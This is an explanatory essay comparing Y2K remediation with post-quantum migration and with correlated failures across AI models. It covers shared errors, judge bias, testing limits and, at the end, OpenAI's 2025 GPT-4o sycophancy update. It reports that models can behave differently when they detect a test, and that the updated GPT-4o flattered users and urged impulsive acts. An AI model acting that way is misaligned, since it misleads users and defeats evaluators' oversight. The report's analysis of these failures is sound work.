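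Secure websites and software updates rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line (key establishment) and lets a computer confirm who issued a file (digital signatures). RSA, one of the most widely used methods, is secure only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers. Ordinary computers can't do this in any useful amount of time, but a large enough quantum computer could, and anyone who had one could attack RSA wherever people use it.

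The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that should be hard for both ordinary and quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started looking for suitable methods in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024.

Estimates of when the danger will arrive are vague. In late 2024, GAO's *Future of Cybersecurity* reported that some experts expected a code-breaking quantum computer within 10 to 20 years, or between about 2034 and 2044. No existing quantum computer can break a common form of RSA, and estimates of how large one would need to be keep changing. In 2021, researchers thought it would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By March 2026, a Google estimate was below 500,000, according to *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration*, an article in the cryptocurrency trade publication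 Crypto Valley Journal that relays an industry report.

Some of the damage may begin before such a computer exists, because spies can record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The arithmetic is the same as for a look-ahead failure. If the computer arrives in year *Q* and a message must stay secret for *L* years, the message is at risk if someone records it after

*Q* − *L*

With *Q* at 2035 and *L* at 15 years, that means anything recorded since 2020. In Y2K, though, people could see look-ahead failures, such as a rejected card or an absurd insurance notice. Someone whose encrypted medical records have been copied sees no sign of it, so early failures of this kind give no warning.

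Because the threat had no date, governments chose dates for the repair. In 2022, the US National Security Agency (NSA) set a target of 2035 for national security systems, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). President Trump set earlier dates for the most important civilian federal systems in June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). A separate rule covers new purchases for national security systems, as Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* explains. The main US dates are now:

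| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods |
| 31 December 2027 | NIST finishes a trial migration of some of its own systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Agencies' most valuable and sensitive systems use post-quantum key establishment; certain contractors must meet the standards, under a rule that regulators still have to propose and adopt |
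| 31 December 2031 | The same agency systems use post-quantum digital signatures |

The method closely resembles the one OMB used in 1998, and OMB is again in charge of much of it. Each agency had 30 days to name someone to lead the work, and must review its inventory of important systems and submit a plan.

The order has gaps that the Y2K rollover did not. It sets no deadline for owners of critical infrastructure who aren't government contractors, as the law-firm summary in Mondaq's *The Next Frontier Of Quantum Innovation* (2026) notes. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that it gives agencies until 2035 to finish, but that date isn't in its text, which therefore sets no deadline for an agency's less important systems. CyberScoop's *Trump executive orders speed up post-quantum migration, boost industry* reports that an agency that misses the new deadline must explain why to OMB,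 but the order itself requires only a plan and makes the whole effort subject to available funding.

Progress has been fast in one area, web traffic. In early 2024, post-quantum methods protected 3% of encrypted web traffic, according to Cloudflare's *Future-proofing using post-quantum cryptography*. By March 2025, they protected 38%. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had switched on the protection by default, and the main browser makers had added support for it. In December 2026, Cloudflare put the share at 73% of human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*.

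All these numbers come from Cloudflare, which sells the service, and the later one may not count the same traffic as the earlier ones. They also measure the easiest part of the job. Certificates, software supply chains and equipment in the field need separate work, and some hardware will have to be replaced because its security checks can't be updated. Cloudflare reported that most businesses were still looking for their vulnerable systems or running small trials.

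In late 2026, AI research raised doubts about both the timetable and the remedy. On 30 November, the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind lattice-based cryptography, which underlies two of the new standards. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for current security but made it less confident about these methods in the long run. Outside cryptographers who reviewed the work agreed that a practical attack was very far away. According to Free Press Journal, one of them, Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan, said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves.

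Two days later, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the agency said that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. It called these discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement that the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin note that the officials didn't say which discoveries they meant, and that the NSA left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

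*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to move quickly. These two messages are compatible but hard to turn into a schedule. The Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny compared the situation to the Y2K disaster that people expected and that never came. In 1998, though, a project manager could tell a doubtful board exactly when it would find out who was right. A manager replacing encryption can't give a date, and has to justify spending now on a danger that may be ten years away or may already be compromising the company's data.

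The uncertainty also affects how organisations should plan. Several of the cryptographers advised them to continue migrating, because the older methods are much easier for a quantum computer to break, but to combine different methods and make them easy to replace. Y2K teams could aim to repair a system once, whereas a new encryption method may itself need replacing, so organisations have to remain able to change it after the official deadlines have passed.

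### Is a date necessary or sufficient?

A fixed date is not enough to make organisations prepare early. Bemer published his warning in 1971, and anyone could have worked out how long was left. The New York Stock Exchange did start early, and by the end of 1996 it had finished a seven-year project that cost $30 million, according to a British parliamentary briefing that Thomas quotes. Few others did the same. In a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations, 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, but only 15% of senior managers were, and only 8% of the organisations had done a full audit.

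Gartner estimated in CIOL that most organisations did not begin serious work until late 1997 or early 1998. Computerworld's *Gartner's global Y2K survey finds widespread disruptions likely* reports that Y2K took 5% of IT budgets in 1997 and 18% in the first half of 1998, and that companies expected it to reach 29% by the end of that year. Everyone faced the same date throughout, but it began to influence most managers only when it was two or three years away. By then, card machines were failing and auditors were asking questions. Older systems that count seconds from 1970 will run out of room in January 2038, and this equally exact date has so far prompted little comparable effort.

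A fixed date is also not strictly necessary. Most of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles gained post-quantum protection years before the 2030 deadline, though nobody knew when the threat would arrive. A few companies could make the change for millions of users, most of whom never had to decide anything. Progress has been slower where each organisation must find and replace its own systems, as most had to for Y2K. A shared date is most valuable in these cases, because it gives thousands of managers the same reason to act and lets them coordinate the connections between their systems.

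The missing date is therefore a smaller obstacle for some AI failures than for others. The provider of a shared model can correct it without waiting for customers to agree on a schedule. When separate developers' models share an error, no date will reveal it to all of them at once, so they need some other reason to look for it. A developer that deploys copies of an agent usually decides when to release them and how much access to give them, and it can make both decisions depend on finishing the safety work. That condition can be stricter than a deadline, but only if the developer is willing to wait.

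## Is the cause of correlated AI failure understood as well as the date bug was?

The Y2K deadline was useful partly because programmers knew what to repair. They could state the date bug in a sentence, search a program for it, and predict the input that would trigger it, usually the year "00". AI researchers can't yet do all three for most correlated failures, although they have measured how often models fail together and have several plausible explanations.

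### What Y2K engineers knew

In January 1997, the British Standards Institution published PD2000-1, a definition of how software should handle the change of century. Thomas reproduces its four rules, which in plainer words are:

1. No current date may interrupt a system's operation.
2. Functions that use dates must work the same way before, during and after 2000.
3. Wherever systems store or exchange a date, the century must be clear, either because the date includes it or because an unambiguous rule supplies it.
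4. Systems must treat 2000 as a leap year.

The rules could be complete because they covered only dates. They applied equally to a payroll program and a lift controller, and programmers could choose how to comply. Four-digit years satisfied the third rule, and so did windowing if the method for working out the century was unambiguous. Contracts and audit standards increasingly referred to PD2000-1, so a customer and a supplier who disagreed about whether a product was ready could check it against a common definition.

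Thomas counts five kinds of fault: two-digit years, clocks in personal computers, clocks in industrial controllers, leap-year rules, and dates with special meanings. Engineers could trace most of them step by step. For example, some personal computers had a battery-powered clock that advanced only the last two digits of the year, while a separate memory location held the century, normally 19. After 1999, such a clock could give the year as 1900. The operating system, DOS, accepted only years from 1980 to 2099, so it rejected 1900 and reset the date to 1980. On many of these machines, entering the correct date once fixed the problem.

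Engineers could deal with a fault without knowing why it existed. Some computers from the mid-1990s had start-up software that rejected any date before 1994 or after 1999 and reset the clock to 1994. Thomas never found out why anyone had designed it that way, but he knew which version did it, what it would do in 2000, and that owners would have to replace either the start-up software or the whole computer.

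People knew what the date bug looked like but not where it was. Kraft had to test 832 industrial controllers to find three or four faulty ones, more than 200 tests for each. The faults were ordinary errors in a subtraction routine, some involving the leap day. Kraft couldn't test just a sample because it considered every controller critical. If one failed, a production line might undercook food, and the company would have to destroy any food it wasn't sure about.

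Business software was easier to search because specialist tools could scan its source code for two-digit years, although many companies no longer had the latest version of all their code. Since Y2K engineers didn't know where every fault was, it is fairer to ask whether AI researchers know what they are looking for than whether they have located every fault.

### How often do separate models make the same mistake?

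Most of the evidence concerns shared-error failures, in which separately built models give the same wrong answer. Researchers usually measure them with multiple-choice questions, because it is easy to see whether two models picked the same wrong option.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On the first leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the second, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

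Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because people who write test questions try to include tempting wrong answers, and two students who had never met might choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. The gap between 60% and 33% therefore reflects both the appeal of some wrong answers and whatever the models have in common.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They gave 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, questions from ten families of benchmarks (standard tests) and ran each question five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly a question drew models towards one particular wrong answer. The pairs still failed together more than this estimate predicted. On a scale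 where 0 is the predicted level and 1 is the maximum, the excess was about 0.14, both for the pairs whose answers to other prompts were closest in meaning and for those furthest apart.

This correction may remove too much. If nearly all 38 models have learned the same misconception, the calculation attributes it to the question, so the most widespread errors would disappear from the result. Without knowing how people would answer the same questions, it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer would also tempt people or reflects a misconception shared by the models.

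Accurate models also agree a great deal simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, allow for this with a score that compares two models' agreement with what their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of ten-option questions right. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time, and they choose the same wrong answer about 0.1% of the time, so the expected agreement is 81.1%. If they actually agree 87% of the time, κ is 5.9/18.9, or about 0.31. (The full version of the score also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

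Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. They estimate that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on their errors more often than an average pair does, by about 13 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 5 on the larger one. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them are common to several models.

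The pattern also appears outside multiple-choice tests. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven models how they would trade in 64 situations with different prices, trends and analysts' views. They removed the part of each response that followed from the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left and found that pairs of more capable models behaved more alike.

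This limits how much anyone gains by averaging many models. If the leftover behaviour of each model has variance σ², and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of the average of *N* models is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*N*

Only the second term shrinks as *N* grows. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for the first term. Averaging eight such models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, whereas averaging eight independent models would reduce it to less than 0.003.

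In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which is the most striking number in this research but also the least reliable. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise.

However, Spiro defines an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Every model's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome, which raises the correlation even if the models have nothing else in common. For example, two forecasters who know nothing might independently name random probabilities near 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25, while each forecaster's guesses have a variance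 of only 0.01. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96, although they share neither information nor bias.

Spiro's three models may well share biases, but a correlation of 0.77 doesn't establish that they do. Spiro compares this figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which come from earlier research rather than from people answering the same 568 questions.

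### A shared mistake that researchers could trace

These studies measure how often models err together but provide little information about what the errors are. An experiment with AI-written software produced knowledge much closer to what Y2K engineers had.

It repeats a well-known test from 1986. At the time, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the result most versions agreed on. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programmers worked from the same specification and did not communicate. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

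In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding tools write programs from the same specification, using 69 combinations of tool, model and programming language. They ran the 48 programs that passed an initial test of 200 cases on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

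Most of the joint failures came from a single mistake in geometry. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the AI-written versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a straight line. They fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

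This fault meets the Y2K standard. Anyone who remembers some geometry can state it, a reviewer can search the code for it, and it is clear that long, flat triangles may trigger it. Ron and colleagues could tell which answers were wrong because they had a detailed specification and their own reference program, which they had checked with 82 tests. The models had also produced ordinary code that people can read. These advantages are often missing elsewhere. If several models give the same bad medical advice, there may be no reference answer to compare it with and no line of code that contains the mistake.

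The experiment also shows how a shared error defeats redundancy. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let each group vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures. About 68% of the groups never failed, while the others failed about 416 times each on average, and no group failed more than 419 times. Most likely, voting removed almost every unusual fault, but when two of the three programs had the circle mistake, they outvoted the third.

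### Why would separate models err alike?

The simplest explanation doesn't involve AI at all, because some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out a version of this argument that the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee had developed for human programmers. Suppose two systems each fail on 1% of easy inputs and 19% of hard ones, and that half of all inputs are hard. Each system fails 10% of the time overall, so if the failures were independent, both would fail together 1% of the time. The actual figure is

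(0.01² + 0.19²)/2 = 1.81%

even if neither system's result on a particular input affects the other's. The additional 0.81% is the covariance between the two systems' chances of failing, which rise and fall together from one input to the next.

Difficulty probably explains some of the errors that student programmers shared in the software experiment. A later analysis of the 1986 programs also traced many of the joint failures to geometric calculations. But difficulty doesn't easily explain why better language models make more similar mistakes. In an analysis they call preliminary, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions.

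Shared training data is the most intuitive explanation that is specific to AI. Developers collect much of the same public text, so their models can learn the same misconceptions, as programmers once learned the same date format. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested an early version of this idea by training separate systems on shared data, and found that the same individuals were reliably more likely to receive bad outcomes from all of them. The experiments used standard fairness data sets and did not test today's large language models.

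Spiro offers more recent but weaker evidence. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters on Metaculus were too optimistic or pessimistic about much the same subjects as the three AI models, with a correlation of 0.87. This would make sense if the models had learned their biases from human writing. But the calculation compares only five subject areas, and on later questions the correlation fell to −0.28. With so few areas, either result could easily be chance. A proper test would require developers to disclose how much their training data overlap, which is one of the checks Ghanem proposes.

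Sharing a base model should have an even stronger effect, since the products start from the same trained system, and sometimes it does. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one of which appears to be the other with vision added, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Sharing a base architecture, or overall design, is a looser connection than sharing a trained model. On the larger leaderboard, models with the same base architecture agreed about 8 percentage points more often than others.

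However, Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing a foundation model did not always make outcomes more alike. The result depended heavily on how they adapted the model to each task. A shared model is therefore a reason to suspect shared errors, but it doesn't guarantee that every product built on it will have them.

The best-documented pattern is that models converge as they become more capable, but this doesn't explain why they do. Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models trained on overlapping data may find the same patterns in it, and note that other researchers dispute a similar theory. They also suggest that training models to give answers people prefer could push them towards the same style of response. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend in models trained to follow instructions, which fits the second idea but doesn't prove it.

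Correlated errors may also have less worrying causes. As models improve, they stop making easy mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong may have one wrong answer that is especially close to the truth. A test's official answer may also be wrong, in which case two good models that both find the right answer will count as making the same mistake.

Training on other models' output is the hardest cause to investigate. If two developers train new models on text from the same older model, both new models can inherit its errors. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, partly to exclude this effect, but that doesn't exclude it if one company trained its model on another's output.

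Kim and colleagues found that when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Two unrelated models seem unlikely to match so closely, but an outsider can't tell whether the cause is a shared base model, training one model on the other's answers, or a mistake in the data.

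Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing existing models, which differ in many ways at once. To isolate a cause, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one respect. Goel and colleagues also call it an open problem to make a model less similar to others without harming its abilities. Thomas could deal with a strange clock without knowing why it existed because he could replace the faulty part. With AI, knowing why the fault exists matters more, because each possible cause may call for a different repair. A developer might need new data, a different base model or a different kind of feedback, and doesn't yet know which.

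### Does using several providers help?

If developers can't remove shared errors, their customers might protect themselves by using models from several companies. Studies seem to disagree about whether this works.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, after allowing for accuracy and other factors. The difference was about 7 points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. In a third test, 20 models rated how well job applicants' CVs matched vacancies, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect in their trading experiment and concluded that adding providers doesn't address the main reason models behave alike.

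The trading result is weak evidence against diversification. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, but say the experiment used seven. Any seven of those eight form 21 pairs, and only three of those pairs come from the same company. Only a very large effect would show up in three pairs. The 21 pairs also aren't independent observations, since each model appears in six of them.

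The software experiment suggests that using different coding tools has a modest benefit. Among pairs of programs that had both failed at least once, 65% of those written with the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those written with different tools. None of the 11 programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed on any of the million inputs. Using Codex alone would therefore have been better than combining several tools, but nobody could have known this before running the test.

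Much of the disagreement comes from unclear comparisons. Two models from different companies may be only slightly more independent than two models from the same company, but both pairs are much more independent than two copies of one model.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model rates highest. If every firm uses the same model for the same job, they all interview the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get none. When the firms used a variety of models, around 20% of applicants were still left out. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job, but using different models prevented much of the exclusion. Whether the models came from one company or several made a fairly small difference.

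The same caution applies when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers without seeing the correct answers. Even after allowing for accuracy, all nine tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A company that buys its checking model from a different supplier still has to find out whether the two models make different mistakes.

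Tieman and Markou offer one way to choose. Their method relies on file compression, which saves space by finding repeated patterns. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of one text and *C*(*xy*) is the compressed size of two texts together, the distance between them is

[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

Suppose one text compresses to 100 kilobytes and another to 120. If they share no patterns, they compress to 220 kilobytes together, and the distance is 1. If they share many patterns and compress to only 130 together, the distance is 0.25. Tieman and Markou collected about 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, measured the distances, and subtracted the part that character frequencies could explain.

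Models that were further apart on this measure tended to share fewer errors on the ten families of tests. The most different pairs had about half as much excess joint failure as the most similar ones. But the overall relationship was weak. The average rank correlation was −0.22 after allowing for capability and similarity of meaning, so the measure explains only about 5% of the remaining variation. The relationship also depends on the subtraction, because without it, models that were further apart tended to share slightly more errors. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models by this method makes a combined system more reliable.

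Even well-chosen models share some influences. Ghanem points out that changing vendors may change the training method and perhaps the base model, but usually not the public data behind both. The models may also receive the same misleading document, or run in the same software with the same instructions. A diverse set of models is worth having, but customers need to measure how independent the models are, because company names are a poor guide.

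### Which AI failures could someone search for?

People can usually state the fault behind a shared-error failure only after they have found it. Once they know about a misconception, such as the circle mistake or an outdated tax rule, they can test every model for it and predict fairly well which requests will trigger it. Four rules were enough to define correct behaviour for dates, but no comparable list covers everything that a general-purpose model might get wrong. Measures such as κ estimate how many errors two models share, which helps an engineer decide how much to rely on a second model, but they don't identify the next shared error.

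In joint action by copies, the agents' similar behaviour is easy to explain because they run on the same model. Predicting what will make that behaviour harmful is much harder. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. When the copies read neutral commentary, every order they placed pushed the price towards the asset's true value. When the commentary consistently claimed that the asset was worth less than it appeared, only 42% to 68% of their orders did, depending on the model.

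The models were the same in both cases, and only their input text had changed. A two-digit year has 100 possible values, and Y2K engineers knew which ones to worry about. An agent may read almost any text as it works, and no engineer can list all the combinations that might lead thousands of copies to make the same harmful choice.

Dependence on one provider is the cause of correlated AI failure that most resembles the date bug. A company can state the problem, which is that certain products will stop if a particular model stops. It can search its software and contracts for that model, and it knows that an outage, a retired model or a faulty update could trigger the failure. As at Kraft, most of the work is checking every product to find the ones that matter.

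The company knows less if the shared model keeps running but gives wrong answers. It can expect its products to make the same mistakes, but it doesn't know which ones, as with separately built models. It may also be unable to find out which products share a model, because a supplier may not say which model its product uses or where that model came from. Kraft could test its own controllers, whereas a customer comparing the Google and Writer models could see that they gave the same wrong answers but would have to ask the companies why.

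## Can a fix for AI systems be checked the way a date fix could?

Y2K engineers had an unusually good way to check whether a repair worked. They could set a system's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999, let it run, and watch what happened. This clock-forward test created the condition that would trigger the failure while the owner still had time to act. Most correlated AI failures have no equivalent test, although AI providers can undo a bad change much faster than Y2K teams could.

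### What happened when owners moved their clocks

In mid-1997, the car maker Chrysler shut down its Sterling Heights assembly plant and turned the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system failed, and nobody could get in or out. The time clocks that recorded working hours also failed, so the company could not have paid its staff. "We got a lot of surprises," said Chrysler's chairman, Robert Eaton, in a report from the International Y2K Cooperation Center that Thomas quotes. Chrysler learned what would happen if it did nothing more than two years before the rollover, and it didn't have to find the faults in the code first.

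Other owners also found faults through testing. When Hawaiian Electric ran its test, "it just stopped working", a systems analyst said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Early birds fix the bug*. If the company had not fixed the fault, some customers might have lost power, and others might have received electricity at too high a frequency, which makes some clocks run fast. At the Millennium Dome in London, engineers set the system clock to 23:55 on 31 December 1999. At midnight, so many errors appeared that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them. The engineers had to correct them all before a VIP reception on the real New Year's Eve. An American missile warning system had malfunctioned in the same kind of test in 1993, according to EBSCO's reference article *Y2K "Crisis"*.

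The best-known story is also one of the least certain. Thomas reports that in mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000 and expected them to run normally, but they could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. He took this story from a website, and the Dome story from the head of the Dome's Y2K project.

*Beating the Millennium Bug* (Madden, 1999) gives a calmer picture of the nuclear industry. Vince Madden directed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which helped review plants' Y2K work. He describes many faults in monitoring equipment, but says several utilities could still shut down their reactors safely because their safety systems were analogue. He doesn't mention the Swedish shutdown, though he describes a Swedish plant that reportedly set the clock on its feedwater controls back eight years to postpone the problem until it could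 replace the computer.

People also retell tests that went badly more often than tests that went well. In March 1999, Électricité de France tested Civaux-2, a new reactor with fully digital controls that had not yet started up. Engineers ran it through the rollover, the leap day in February 2000, and 9 September 1999, a row of nines that some programs might misread as a special code. They reported no anomalies. Tokyo Electric ran a similar test at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant during an annual shutdown. Madden explains that many utilities ran such tests after finishing their repairs. Utilities could therefore use the same procedure to persuade a doubtful manager before the work began and to check the repairs afterwards.

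Testing a date fix was informative because anyone could enter the date that triggered the failure, and because ordinary software generally does the same thing whenever it starts with the same clock and data. If a program ran through a simulated midnight without trouble, its owner had good reason to expect the same at the real one, and repeating the test 10,000 times would have added very little.

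### Where the clock-forward test fell short

An organisation could test only the systems it controlled, so two organisations' systems could each pass their tests and still fail when they exchanged data. Suppose a hospital uses windowing to treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, while its insurer treats 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. In 2000, the hospital sends the record of a patient born in 1925, with the birth year stored as "25". The insurer's program treats this as 2025 and calculates the patient's age as −25 instead of 75. Thomas notes that preventing such mismatches could require detailed coordination across a whole supply chain.

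Some faults also took longer than a few minutes to appear. At 4 a.m. on 1 January 2000, equipment that reported runway visibility at British airfields made a routine check with its master computer. Their dates did not match, and the equipment shut down. The shutdown did no harm because the weather was fine and nobody was flying. But a test that stopped an hour after a simulated midnight would have missed the fault. Thomas had audited the Y2K programme of NATS, the air traffic control service that used the equipment.

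The Pentagon lost satellite intelligence after engineers tested a Y2K patch only in sections. The patch was for a US ground station that processed data from intelligence satellites around the clock, and officials were unwilling to switch the station off for an end-to-end test. The sections turned out to be incompatible, as the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, explained two weeks later in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000). He compared the system to an artificial lung, which nobody can stop to try out a repair.

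The patch failed at midnight Greenwich Mean Time, early evening in Washington. For two to three hours, officials could not process any data from the system, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. Staff then set up a manual backup, which started at about 50% of normal capacity and reached about 90% over the next two days. By then, engineers had the main system working again.

Thomas describes a much more serious failure, in which only a "trickle" of data arrived for several days. The Chicago Tribune reported that the photographic satellites were all but blinded for nearly three days, but Bacon denied this. The Pentagon had good reason to play the failure down and would not discuss the details, so outsiders can't determine how serious it was. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists thought the Pentagon had been lucky. In *Blind Spy*, a report for Voice of America, Randle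 (2000) quotes him as saying that a major military crisis that weekend would have made the failure "a real problem".

Journalists at the briefing noticed a weakness in Bacon's explanation. He insisted that other intelligence systems had covered the gap. If so, the Pentagon could have shut the system down for a full test and relied on the others. Bacon replied that officials had expected the patch to work and preferred to keep the system running.

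Even so, Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch* reports that this was the only significant Y2K breakdown among several thousand Pentagon systems that staff had repaired for $3.6 billion. The comparison only suggests that end-to-end testing made the difference, because Bacon didn't say how many of the other systems had been tested that way.

### Why AI has no clock to move

One type of correlated AI failure has something like a clock-forward test. A company worried that its products will stop when a provider's model stops can block its connection to that model for an hour and see what happens. Like Chrysler's test, this reveals dependencies missing from the inventory. The test works equally well for an unexpected outage and a planned retirement of the model.

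Wrong answers are much harder to provoke, because the trigger is usually some text. This is true both of products built on one model and of separately built models that share an error. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, sequences of 20 words. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. Many AI products also generate text partly at random, so a product that answers a question correctly once may answer it wrongly the next time.

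Developers can test every model for a known error, such as an outdated tax rule, and repeat the test after correcting it, but errors that nobody has thought of are hard to find.

Joint action by copies is even harder to check, because the trigger may be a situation rather than a piece of text. Suppose a thousand copies of a trading agent behave well until prices fall, then all sell at once and push prices down further. A test of one copy would show a reasonable decision to sell. To see the harm, the developer has to run many copies together in a simulated market that responds to their trades roughly as a real one would.

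### How much can a clean test prove?

Since developers can't try every input, they test a sample and draw a statistical conclusion from it. Suppose a model fails on a proportion *p* of requests. The probability that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

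For large *n*, the solution is very close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03%.

A failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, since the calculation gives only an upper limit. Lowering that limit to one failure per billion uses would take about three billion clean tests. In spring 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, by its developer, OpenAI. Two questions from each of them would have made a billion uses in a week.

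The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If a set of 10,000 questions consists of 100 problems, each worded in 100 ways, and the wording makes no difference to the model, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests. The limit then rises from 0.03% to 3%.

A larger problem is that the tests must resemble real use. If 1% of requests are in a language the testers left out, and the model gets all of them wrong, it could pass every test and still fail ten million times in a billion uses. Models can also sometimes detect a test and behave differently, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

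A backup model is less useful if it tends to fail on the same inputs as the main one. Suppose two models each pass 10,000 tests, so that each has a failure rate of at most 0.03%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on at most 90 inputs in a billion, but if they always failed on the same inputs, that number could be as high as 300,000. To distinguish between these cases, testers have to give both models the same inputs and count how often both fail, because separate tests only measure each model's own failure rate.

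When a system consists of many copies of an agent, the whole group has to be tested, so each test requires running every copy. Ten thousand tests of a group of 1,000 agents require ten million agent runs. The copies within one test don't count as separate tests, because they may all respond to the same event in the same way.

### The GPT-4o update

A date repair was usually a local edit. A programmer who added a windowing rule changed the lines that compared dates and left the rest of the program alone. Programmers could easily miss a place that needed the rule, as Thomas notes, but they knew which lines they had changed. A language model's behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings, and training adjusts many of them at once. Retraining a model to improve one kind of answer can therefore change unrelated answers.

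OpenAI discovered how badly this could go in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Pleasing people at the expense of honesty in this way is called sycophancy. This was a shared-model failure in which the service kept running but behaved badly for a great many people at once.

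OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the change happened. After a model's initial training, OpenAI gives it prompts, scores its responses, and adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right.

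Before the release, OpenAI ran the updated model through its standard evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users but also covered sensitive subjects such as suicide and health.

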